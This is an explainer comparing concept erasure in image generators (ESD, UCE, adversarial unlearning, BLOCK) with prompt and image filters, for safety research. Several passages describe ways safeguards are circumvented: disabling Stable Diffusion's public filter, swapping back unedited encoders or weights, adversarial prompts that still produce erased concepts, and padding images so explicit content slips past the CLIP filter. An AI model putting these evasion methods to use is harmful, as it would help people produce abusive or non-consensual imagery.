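# Removing harmful concepts from image generators versus filtering their outputs

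## How image generators work and where a safeguard can sit

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It learns to do this from a very large collection of captioned images, and after training it can usually make pictures its developer does not want it to make. The developer can change the model so that it no longer makes them, or leave the model unchanged and check the prompts it receives and the pictures it produces.

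A developer can try to remove a harmful concept from an image generator by deleting images of it from the dataset before training (training-data filtering) or by altering the trained model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the network produces (concept erasure, or "unlearning"). A concept here means anything a picture can be judged to show or not show, such as an object, a person's likeness, an art style or nudity. The developer can also filter what goes into or comes out of the generator. A prompt filter checks the user's text before any image exists, and an image filter is a classifier that checks the finished picture and blocks it if it looks harmful. How well each of these methods works depends a good deal on how the generator makes a picture.

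### From noise to picture

Most research on erasure concerns latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) and the open model Stable Diffusion made popular. "Diffusion" refers to the training, in which developers add random noise to many images, at every level from faint to total, and train a network to predict the noise they added. To generate a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and gradually subtracts the noise that the network predicts.

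Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and producing 50,000 samples that way took about five days on a single high-end processor, according to Rombach and colleagues. Because most of the data in a digital image describes detail that the eye barely registers, they first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers (the latent) and the other restores it. The diffusion takes place on this grid, which is why the method is called latent diffusion.

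Generation then runs as follows.

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word.
2. The program fills a latent with random numbers. A different draw gives a different picture for the same prompt.
3. The denoising network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the text vectors, and predicts the noise. The program removes some of it and repeats the step. *Lens*, an image model that the Microsoft Lens Team (2026), in *Lens*, described, takes 20 such steps by default.
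4. The decoder half of the autoencoder turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

In Stable Diffusion, the text enters the denoising network through cross-attention layers, in which each region of the picture draws on the text vectors most relevant to it. Other layers also contribute to how a concept is drawn. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares two similar generated pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Only the cross-attention layers depended on the word, while other layers contributed the features of a car in both cases. The program has no list of concepts to look up, and an engineer could not remove cars from it by deleting them in a single place.

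### Guidance

Generators also use a device that strengthens the prompt's hold on the picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without a description of the image, by randomly leaving the description out of some training examples. At each step of generation the network then makes two predictions, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + s × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

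Here z is the noisy latent, c the encoded prompt, ∅ an empty prompt, ε the network's noise prediction and s the guidance scale. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. The formula multiplies this difference by s and adds it to the prediction without the prompt. *Generative Models* (2026) describes three cases: at s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 the program overshoots that prediction, pushing the picture away from what the model would have drawn unprompted. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) times the prompted prediction minus w times the unprompted one, so s = 1 + w.) Increasing s makes individual pictures cleaner but reduces the variety among them.

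If c describes an unwanted concept and the bracket has a minus sign, the same arithmetic moves each step away from that concept. Methods that steer a model during generation use this directly, and one family of erasure methods uses it to make a training target.

### What newer models changed

Stable Diffusion's denoising network was a U-Net, built mainly from image-processing layers called convolutions. *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes a general move since then to transformers, the architecture behind language models, combined with a training method called flow matching. Under flow matching, the developer mixes a clean latent x with noise ε along a straight line, (1 − σ)x + σε, where σ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the line's direction, ε − x, and the program follows the line back from noise to picture. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution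 Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, shows that this objective can be rewritten as noise prediction with a different weighting of the noise levels, so flow matching differs from noise prediction less than its terminology suggests.

The overall layout has also survived. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) still divides a current generator into a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder. The text encoder has grown. *Lens* pairs an image network of 3.8 billion parameters with a language model of 20 billion parameters used only to process the prompt.

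Some of the changes do affect safeguards. Developers often train guidance into the weights, so that the network gives the guided prediction in one evaluation. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) notes this for FLUX, a widely used open-weight family, and the fast version of *Lens* needs only four steps and no guidance formula. A safeguard that alters the formula has to be reworked for such a model. Erasure methods that target particular U-Net layers also have to be adapted, which is why *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) and several other recent papers rebuild erasure for FLUX. Filters avoid this problem because they handle only text and pixels. But commercial systems commonly pass the user's prompt through a language model that adds detail before generation, as Abdulrahman and colleagues describe, so a prompt filter that checks only the user's own words may not check the text the image model receives.

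### Teaching a finished model something new

Three tools for adapting a trained generator recur throughout the debate, because people use them both to install safeguards and to remove them.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of images. It can adjust every weight and takes far less computation than training from scratch, but it produces another full-sized model.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed it for language models in *LoRA*. It freezes the original weights and learns only a correction to them, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, a rank-4 correction takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. On the language model GPT-3, this cut the file that stores an adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can attach the correction,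 remove it, swap it for another or merge it permanently into the weights. *FlowErase-OPD* packs the erasure of several concepts into one LoRA, but a LoRA can also add a concept.

Textual inversion does not change the model. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) take three to five pictures of, say, a particular teapot and search for a new input vector that makes the model draw it. A user can then place the vector in any sentence, like an invented word. In the paper's comparisons, written descriptions by human annotators failed to reproduce finer features such as the teapot's colour pattern, while the learned vector captured them. A model can therefore be able to draw something that no ordinary wording brings out, so an erased model may still be able to draw the erased concept even if typing its name produces no sign of it.

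### Five places for a safeguard

Who can undo a safeguard depends on how people access the model. Users of a hosted service can reach the model only through the operator's website or programming interface, and the weights stay on the operator's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer has no control over what happens after that, and that modified open models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

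| Place | What the safeguard does | Who can switch it off on a hosted service | Who can switch it off on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keeps images of the concept out of the dataset | The operator, by training the model further | Nobody directly; anyone can try to add the concept by fine-tuning |
| Weights | Alters the trained model so that it stops drawing the concept | The operator, by going back to the earlier weights | Nobody directly; anyone can try to reverse it by fine-tuning, or use an unaltered copy if one is in circulation |
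| Steering during generation | Pushes each denoising step away from the concept | The operator | Anyone who runs the model, by leaving the step out |
| Prompt filter | Blocks the request before generation | The operator | Anyone who runs the model, by not running the filter |
| Image filter | Blocks the finished picture | The operator | Anyone who runs the model, by not running the filter |

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) classes steering as a kind of concept erasure, with Safe Latent Diffusion as an early example. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) offers a version for flow-matching models that requires no training. But steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and runs in the code around them, so users can disable it, as they can a filter, once the model is public. Gandikota and colleagues begin their case for erasure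 with the first release of Stable Diffusion, which came with a simple image filter that users could easily disable because the code was public too.

For an open-weight model, the safeguards in the table fall into two groups by how they can be undone. A small change to the code removes a filter or a steering step, while undoing a change to the data or the weights takes training. How much training it takes is an open question, and researchers call that amount of work tamper resistance.

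Users of a hosted service don't have access to any of this, and the operator can combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtered training data, a language-model check on each request, a second check on all text and images that reach the generator, and a check on the finished picture before the user sees it. Businesses that build on such a service can't turn the safeguards off either. *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the programming interface rejected requests that succeeded in ChatGPT, even at its "low" moderation setting.

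### Misses and false alarms

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. With a given classifier, an operator can usually lower one rate only by raising the other.

Because most requests are harmless, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter misses 5% of the harmful requests and blocks 2% of the harmless ones. The filter lets 50 harmful requests through and blocks 19,980 harmless ones, which make up about 95% of all the requests it blocks.

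Published failure rates also depend on which prompts they count. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, and for one of its two models, 1.09% of those prompts ended with a violating image on the screen. But 77.0% of the prompts yielded a harmless picture, which left the safeguards nothing to catch. As a share of only the cases that the safeguards either blocked or let through, the miss rate is about 5%. This estimate is rough, since some of the blocked prompts might have produced something harmless.

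### Why the tolerable failure rate differs

Child sexual abuse material leaves the least room for error. Each image is a serious harm and, in many countries, a crime to make or possess. Blocking the whole category barely affects legitimate users, so an operator has good reason to accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* commits the company to reporting all instances, and Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* threatens a permanent ban for any violation. But Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* objects that buyers of detection tools typically cannot learn a product's miss rate on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

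A single non-consensual intimate image is enough to harm someone. These images are hard to prevent because nudity is lawful and common in art and medicine, and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A developer can remove nudity altogether and lose its legitimate uses, or try to detect real people and risk missing those who are not famous.

Imitations of real people range more widely, from deepfakes to ordinary satire such as a cartoon of a head of government. OpenAI warns that the added realism of its 2.5 models could, without safeguards, allow more convincing political and sexual deepfakes. But a filter strict enough to stop every forgery would also stop much of the satire. The acceptable number of misses depends on what the picture shows the person doing.

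The complaint about copying artists' styles is that a generator able to work "in the style of" a named living artist may devalue that artist's own work. This complaint had already led to a lawsuit when Gandikota and colleagues wrote. The damage builds up over thousands of pictures, so a safeguard that stops nine in ten of them prevents most of it, but the same success rate would be a failure for child sexual abuse material.

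## The case for removing a concept from the model's weights

The main argument for concept erasure is that users of an open-weight model can leave out an image filter, but if the weights themselves no longer produce a concept, there is no separate component to remove. Gandikota and colleagues, who developed the erasure method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), cite a 2022 tutorial that, according to its title, shows how to remove Stable Diffusion's filter in five seconds. In their abstract, they describe erasure as permanent and claim that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Elsewhere in the paper, they write only that users cannot easily circumvent it. This is a weaker claim, because a single successful attack would disprove the first one but would disprove this one only if the attack took little work.

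Later researchers make the same argument about newer harms. Recent models can write legible words in pictures, including slurs and sexual terms. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues considered rewriting the prompts that cause this and censoring the finished pictures. They object to both mainly because a user who runs the model locally can skip these steps. Instead, they used LoRA to fine-tune the layers that draw lettering. Each training example pairs a prompt containing an offensive word with a picture that shows a harmless word in its place, so the model learns to write the harmless one.

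On a hosted service, users cannot remove the filter, so supporters of erasure need a different argument. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, object that a filter leaves the model's internal knowledge unchanged. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, similarly write that keyword lists and image classifiers do not address the root cause of unsafe pictures. So when a filter misses something, the user gets whatever the model produces, which may be harmless if the concept has been erased.

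Erasing a concept also takes much less computation than training a model on data that leaves it out. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to Gandikota and colleagues, and a developer who later discovered another problem would have to start again. ESD needs only the concept's name. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* that takedown demands keep arriving, and no developer could retrain a large model for each one.

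### How Erased Stable Diffusion works

ESD starts from a definition of what the edited model should draw when it receives the concept's name. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces picture x, and P(c|x) the probability that picture x shows concept c. The target is

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

where η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, one of which has a 90% chance of counting as a church and the other a 1% chance. At η = 1, the division makes the second picture 90 times as likely as the church, and at η = 2 it makes it 8,100 times as likely. But the church's probability never reaches zero. Even a model that matched this target perfectly would occasionally draw one.

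A diffusion model has no separate classifier to supply P(c|x). Bayes' rule gets around this by writing it as P(x|c)P(c)/P(x), which uses only the probability of the picture with and without the prompt. Taking logarithms, and then the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its probability fastest), gives

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x)]

P(c) drops out because it does not depend on the picture. A statistical result called Tweedie's formula connects these gradients to the network's noise predictions, which are the same quantities up to a scaling factor. With ε₀ for the original network and the rest of the notation as in the guidance formula, the target becomes

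target = ε₀(z, ∅) − η[ε₀(z, c) − ε₀(z, ∅)]

This is the guidance formula with a scale of −η. ESD trains the weights to produce the formula's result, whereas a steering method would calculate something similar during every generation.

1. The program makes two copies of the model and freezes one of them, the teacher.
2. The other copy receives the concept's name as a prompt and partly denoises a random latent.
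3. The teacher predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. The program adjusts the unfrozen copy so that its own prediction for the name moves closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, using one latent each time. They don't need a set of example pictures, because the model generates its own.

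Each noise prediction consists of thousands of numbers. If the teacher predicts 0.2 for one of them with the empty prompt and 0.8 with the concept's name, the name contributes 0.6, so at η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Guidance then magnifies the change. At a scale of 7.5, the setting in the paper's image-quality tests, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.7. If training has left the unprompted prediction at 0.2, the edited model's is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3, so the concept's name now pushes the picture away from the concept as strongly as it used to pull it closer.

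### Which layers to train

The effect depends on which weights the developer changes. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, which respond to the words of the prompt, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, prompts with his name no longer produced that style, and other artists' styles hardly changed.

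ESD-u changes all the other layers, which help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed traces of that style from images in the styles of other artists. This broader erasure is a fault when the target is an artist's style, but it is useful for nudity, which often appears when the prompt does not ask for it.

Gandikota and colleagues tested how well they had removed nudity using Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a public set of 4,703 prompts, many of which contain no explicit term. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 134 of those from ESD-u, a reduction of 83%. They also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and asked each edited model for 500 pictures of the erased object. On average, a classifier recognised the object in 12.6% of the pictures, down from 78.2%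 before the edit. The rate fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for the French horn, but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for the church. In such failures, ESD tended to remove a distinctive detail, such as the crosses on churches, and leave the rest.

In a test of removing artists' styles, 13 participants compared a picture with five genuine works and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Other genuine works by the artist scored 3.85 on average, and the unedited model's imitations scored 3.21. When ESD-x was used to remove the style, the imitations scored 1.12, compared with 2.00 for the steering method Safe Latent Diffusion.

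### Editing the weights with a formula

ESD has to train the model again for every concept. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a single calculation. Their method, UCE, edits two tables of weights in each cross-attention layer. One table turns a text vector into a "key", which determines how strongly each region of the picture responds to the word, and the other turns it into a "value", the information that those regions receive. In both cases the layer multiplies the table W by the text vector c. UCE looks for the new table that minimises

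Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

W₀ is the original table. E is the set of concepts to erase, each with a text vector cᵢ and a replacement cᵢ*. The sum over E is small when the erased name produces what its replacement used to produce. An artist's name might get the output of the word "art", and "nudity" the output of an empty prompt. P is the set of concepts to keep, and the sum over P is small when their outputs stay as they were. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line through points, and it has an exact solution:

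W = (Σ_E W₀cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket pairs each desired output with the text vector that should produce it. The inverted bracket corrects for the size of the text vectors and the overlap among them.

UCE reduced recognition of the ten objects that ESD had erased to an average of 2.6%, with churches at 8.4%. It could erase 100 artists at once before the quality of other pictures suffered. According to Kim and Qi, a later method that combines this kind of formula with some training handles more than 1,000 changes at once.

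The formula is a compromise, though, and it works less well when concepts overlap. Suppose each text vector were a single number and W₀ were 2. A concept to erase has c = 1 and should now produce 1, while a concept to keep also has c = 1 and should still produce 2. The solution is W = (1 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 1.5, which half erases the first concept and damages the second. Real text vectors contain hundreds of numbers and rarely coincide, but those of related concepts do overlap. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, proved that a preserved concept that overlaps with the erased one must change by at least a certain fraction of the intended edit. Their method permits only changes that leave the outputs of all listed concepts unchanged, so it cannot edit a concept whose vector is a combination of vectors on that list. *Empty SPACE* (2026) keeps UCE's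 objective but solves it in repeated steps, producing a table in which many weights are zero.

Repeated edits also interfere with one another. When Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from a model one after another, UCE also removed celebrities the model was supposed to keep. Their own formula, which holds the shared replacement fixed and keeps new edits from overlapping with old ones, reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 88.0% to 3.5% and largely preserved the others.

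### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent is an older and simpler idea than ESD and UCE, and unlike them it doesn't specify what the model should produce in place of the concept. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error in denoising example pictures, whereas gradient ascent adjusts them to increase that error on pictures of the unwanted concept. Because the error has no upper limit, a developer has to stop early or mix in ordinary training on pictures the model should still handle, since otherwise the damage spreads to everything else.

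Erasure with a task vector reverses a change in the weights that a developer has already measured. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, describe a version by Pham and colleagues from 2024. The developer first fine-tunes the model to draw the concept more strongly. Subtracting the original weights θ₀ from the fine-tuned weights θ₁ gives the task vector, and the developer then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

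θ_new = θ₀ − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.3, then at α = 1 the edited weight is 0.7. The final step involves no prompt, so the edit does not target one particular wording as UCE's does. But it assumes that if a change to the weights strengthens a concept, the opposite change weakens it, which may not hold in a network with many layers.

### Training against attacks

Erasing a concept by targeting its name may leave other inputs that still produce the concept. Several methods therefore include an attack in the erasure process. Yin and colleagues describe the common pattern as a two-stage loop in which the program searches for a text input that still produces the concept, then changes the weights so that this input no longer does.

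*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds this loop to UCE in a method called RECE. After each edit, RECE calculates the text vector whose output from the edited tables is closest to the concept's old output. It then erases that vector with UCE's formula and repeats the process, three times for nudity and once for an artist's style. At first, erasing these vectors ruined unrelated pictures. Gong and colleagues proved that erasing a vector of zeros would leave the model unchanged, so they added a penalty that keeps each new vector small.

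They also compared several methods on the I2P prompts without an attack. The detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 186 after UCE, 121 after ESD-u and 66 after RECE. UCE's weaker result fits the pattern seen with ESD, since UCE changes only cross-attention and many of these prompts never name nudity. The totals are only a rough guide to explicit content, because more than half of the original 646 were feet, bellies and armpits. Without those three categories, the counts are 304, 75, 33 and 18. The methods rank in the same order, and each shows a somewhat larger percentage reduction.

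AdvUnlearn, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applies the loop to ESD. At each round it looks for an altered prompt c* that makes the current model draw the concept, and then trains the model to reduce

ESD loss for c* + γ × average of ‖ε(z, c̃) − ε₀(z, c̃)‖²

where the ESD loss is the squared distance from the ESD target. The second term covers a "retain set" of harmless prompts c̃ and penalises the edited model for departing from the original on them, with γ setting the weight of the penalty. Without this term, the training made the model harder to attack but noticeably worsened ordinary pictures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that training the text encoder worked better than training the U-Net, and that they could use the resulting encoder in other diffusion models.

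STEREO, a 2025 method that Lee and colleagues summarise, first collects strong adversarial prompts and then erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning.

The search accounts for much of the computation. At every step, the program has to average the network's error over many random noise levels to judge how well an input brings out the concept. AdvUnlearn saves time by drawing only one noise level per step. Yin and colleagues showed that such shortcuts produce text vectors that match the concept less closely, so the training erases less of it. Their method, S-GRACE, uses a single sample for the whole search but adds a term that keeps the vector close in meaning to the concept's name, which partly offsets this problem.

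### Carrying erasure over to newer models

ESD's formula can be applied to flow-matching models, because a flow-matching prediction converts into a noise prediction and the ESD target takes the same form in either. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues nonetheless call ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, because ESD relies on a fixed noise schedule and the newer model uses flow matching. Researchers have run adapted versions of ESD on FLUX, another flow-matching model, but the results are poor. In a comparison in *FlowErase-OPD* on the I2P prompts, a detector counted 602 exposed body parts from FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the model, and 419 after ESD. This 30% reduction is far below what ESD achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Part of the reason may be that these tests ran FLUX at a guidance scale of 1, which does not magnify the edit. In the worked example, the result would stay at −0.4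 instead of reaching −4.3.

*FlowErase-RL* replaces the fixed target with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output and changes the weights to make high-scoring output more likely. The model generates a group of pictures for each prompt, and the training favours those that score above the group's average. For nudity, the score combines a nudity classifier's result with how well the picture matches the same prompt without the nudity. For objects and styles, it uses only the match with the cleaned prompt. A separate score on unrelated prompts protects the model's other abilities, and the program spends more time on these prompts when the erasure is going well. On the same test, this method reduced the count from 602 to 53. The training in effect builds an image filter into the weights, and it may build in the filter's errors too, since a picture that the classifier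 wrongly accepts earns a good score.

FlowErase-OPD combines twelve such single-concept models into one. A new LoRA learns to imitate each of them on its own concept and the original model on ordinary captions. The combined model left 66 exposed body parts, compared with 168 when FlowErase-RL was used to erase all twelve concepts together. During training, the program switches the LoRA off to recover the original model. Users could do the same if a developer published the LoRA as a separate file, so the developer would have to merge it into the weights before release.

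*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the narrow layer that passes the text encoder's output to the rest of the network. Its method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to give the same output through a large set of separate features. Only 32 of these features are active for any one piece of text. BLOCK finds the features that respond to the concept's name and rewires them to produce what empty text would produce. It works on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and also on Infinity, which builds a picture at successively finer scales instead of using diffusion.

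The erasure score is the share of pictures in which a vision-language model does not recognise the erased concept. On FLUX, BLOCK scores 93.2% for objects and 88.6% for styles. The object result is strong because the vision-language model recognised 95.3% of objects before the edit. But it recognised the intended style in only 31.8% of the unedited pictures, so a method that did nothing would score about 68% on styles. UCE's score of 67.4% on styles amounts to no erasure. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, UCE removed objects more often than BLOCK (84.5% against 68.0%).

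Kumar, Joly and colleagues say their edit cannot be removed, even by someone with full access to the weights. That claim is more plausible when a developer edits a model before first releasing it. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are already public, so a user could copy the old layer back from them.

The same problem is more serious for methods that edit only the text encoder, among them AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and two methods from 2026. Lee and colleagues adjust the encoder's first block so that the last block's output for "Van Gogh", for example, moves towards "painting". They chose these blocks because earlier studies had traced visual attributes to the first, while the full meaning of a prompt forms only in the last. Their edited encoder also works in FLUX without further training.

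TEA, by Farashah and colleagues, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. A second network predicts from the encoder's output which prompt in a pair contains the concept, and training changes the encoder until the network can no longer do so. Farashah and colleagues prove that if no classifier of a suitable kind can distinguish the encoder's outputs for prompts with the concept from its outputs for prompts without it, the model will draw the concept equally often for both. This guarantee holds only on average over a given collection of prompts, so it doesn't cover a prompt that an attacker chooses from outside that collection.

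An edited encoder is a separate component, so it is easy to reuse and also easy to replace. Many generators use the encoders CLIP and T5, whose original weights are public. Even if a developer never released an unedited version of the whole model, a user could download the original encoder and put it back without any training.

### What erasure costs to run

The authors of these methods report the following costs.

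| Method | What it changes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention layers or all the others | 1,000 training updates per concept |
| UCE | Cross-attention tables | Under a minute |
| RECE | Cross-attention tables | 3 seconds |
| Double Projections | Attention tables | A few seconds |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 4 minutes per concept |
| TEA | Text encoder | Seconds |
| BLOCK, on FLUX | The layer between text encoder and image network | About 90 minutes once, then 1 second per concept |

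These figures come from different models and hardware, so small differences between rows mean little. All of the methods need only a tiny fraction of the 150,000 processor-hours it took to train Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the developer does most of the computation only once. BLOCK also adds 0.43 seconds to the time FLUX takes to generate each picture.

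## The case for filtering prompts and finished images

An image filter checks the finished picture, so it can work without the prompt. Erasure has to cover every input that might produce a concept, which is why methods such as RECE and AdvUnlearn search for those inputs and train against them. A filter for churches only has to recognise a church, whether the user typed the word, described a steeple and stained glass, or asked for a village and got a church in the background.

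Filtering also leaves the generator's abilities intact. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PromptGuard*, point out that changing a model to remove harmful content can make its harmless pictures worse. Filters avoid this damage but add computation to every request. Keeping the generator intact matters most when a concept is harmful only in some settings. A medical publisher and a children's app can share one generator and filter nudity differently. If the developer erased nudity from the generator, the publisher would lose it too.

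An operator can also change a filter within hours, if the change only adds an entry to a list or a sentence to a written policy. A mistaken rule is just as easy to reverse. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a late addition, made after a bioweapons expert found that a few of the model's pictures were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images, and its filter now applies that policy to everything that enters or leaves the generator.

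Filters can be stricter for some customers than for others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that takes text and images and returns a score for each category of harm as well as a yes-or-no flag. A business can set its own threshold on those scores. APIYI, which resells access to Google's image models, describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, along with child-safety protections that no customer can switch off.

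Finally, a filter can record who asked for what. Removing a concept from a model doesn't tell the operator when someone requests it, unless the operator also checks prompts or images. A service that logs blocked requests can notice when one account triggers fifty blocks in an evening. OpenAI combines automated detection of biological misuse with human review, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

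All of these advantages depend on the operator running the filter, so they mostly apply to hosted services.

### Checking the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes very little computation, and anyone can see why it blocked a request. But it blocks "chicken breast" if the list contains "breast". It also misses misspellings and descriptions that avoid the listed words, as many I2P prompts do.

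A text classifier learns from labelled examples instead, so it can take the rest of the sentence into account. But it can't be right by everyone's standards if the people who labelled its examples disagreed. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had at least three people label each of the 34,248 examples in *AEGIS2.0*, a dataset for training filters on chatbot conversations, and the labels agreed only about 74% of the time. Labellers could also mark ambiguous cases as "needs caution", which lets an operator decide later whether to block them.

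Another kind of filter compares the prompt's embedding, the vector that represents its meaning, with the embeddings of harmful concepts. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

An embedding filter blocks a prompt if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of any listed concept exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Latent Guard, which Yuan and colleagues cite as a filter of prompt embeddings, adds a small trained network to the generator's text encoder. This network places a prompt close to any listed concept that the prompt contains, even if the wording differs. The operator can extend the list without retraining the network.

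Some systems change the prompt instead of blocking it. POSI, another method Yuan and colleagues describe, uses a language model to rewrite unsafe prompts as safe ones. Their own method, PromptGuard, adds learned vectors to the end of every prompt, one each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. To train the vectors, the researchers edited the unsafe part of each example picture and kept the rest. They then adjusted the vectors to move the generator's noise predictions towards the edited picture and away from the original. On average, one automated classifier flagged 5.84% of the resulting pictures as unsafe, and a second flagged 6.18%. Like a steering step, the added vectors leave the generator's weights unchanged.

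A prompt filter saves computation by stopping requests for pictures that the service would have to block anyway. It can also use information that the picture lacks. For example, a photorealistic face doesn't show whether the person exists, but the prompt may name them. But the filter has to predict what the generator will draw, and the same prompt can produce a harmless picture from one random starting point and a harmful one from another.

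### How the Stable Diffusion filter worked

The image filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is a good example because its code was public. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out its design from that code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the vector for the word "bicycle" is fairly close to the vectors for photographs of bicycles.

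1. The generator makes a picture from the user's prompt.
2. CLIP's image encoder converts the picture into a vector v.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between v and each of 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, which represent unwanted concepts.
4. If cos(v, cᵢ) is above the threshold tᵢ for any of the 17 concepts, the program blacks out the picture.

The program also compares v with three "special care" vectors. If v is close to any of them, it lowers the 17 thresholds, so it blocks some pictures that would otherwise have passed.

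The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP's text encoder and comparing the results with the published vectors. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. The filter did not check for violence, gore or realistic pictures of real people.

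The three special-care concepts all described children, but they only made the check for sexual content stricter. The filter had no check for violence, so violent pictures of children passed too.

The filter also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to block. CLIP gives the whole picture a single vector, so unrelated detail reduces the picture's similarity to the forbidden concept. Suppose a filter blocks any picture whose similarity to the bicycle vector, (1, 0), is above 0.6. A picture of only a bicycle might have that same vector, and so a similarity of 1. Adding an equally prominent street scene might change the vector to (1, 1), with a similarity of 0.71, and a busier street might change it to (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.45. The filter would then pass the picture, although the bicycle is still there. With one prompt that added unrelated detail, about half of the explicit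 pictures got through. Rando and colleagues suggest checking each part of the picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

They also found false alarms. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts.

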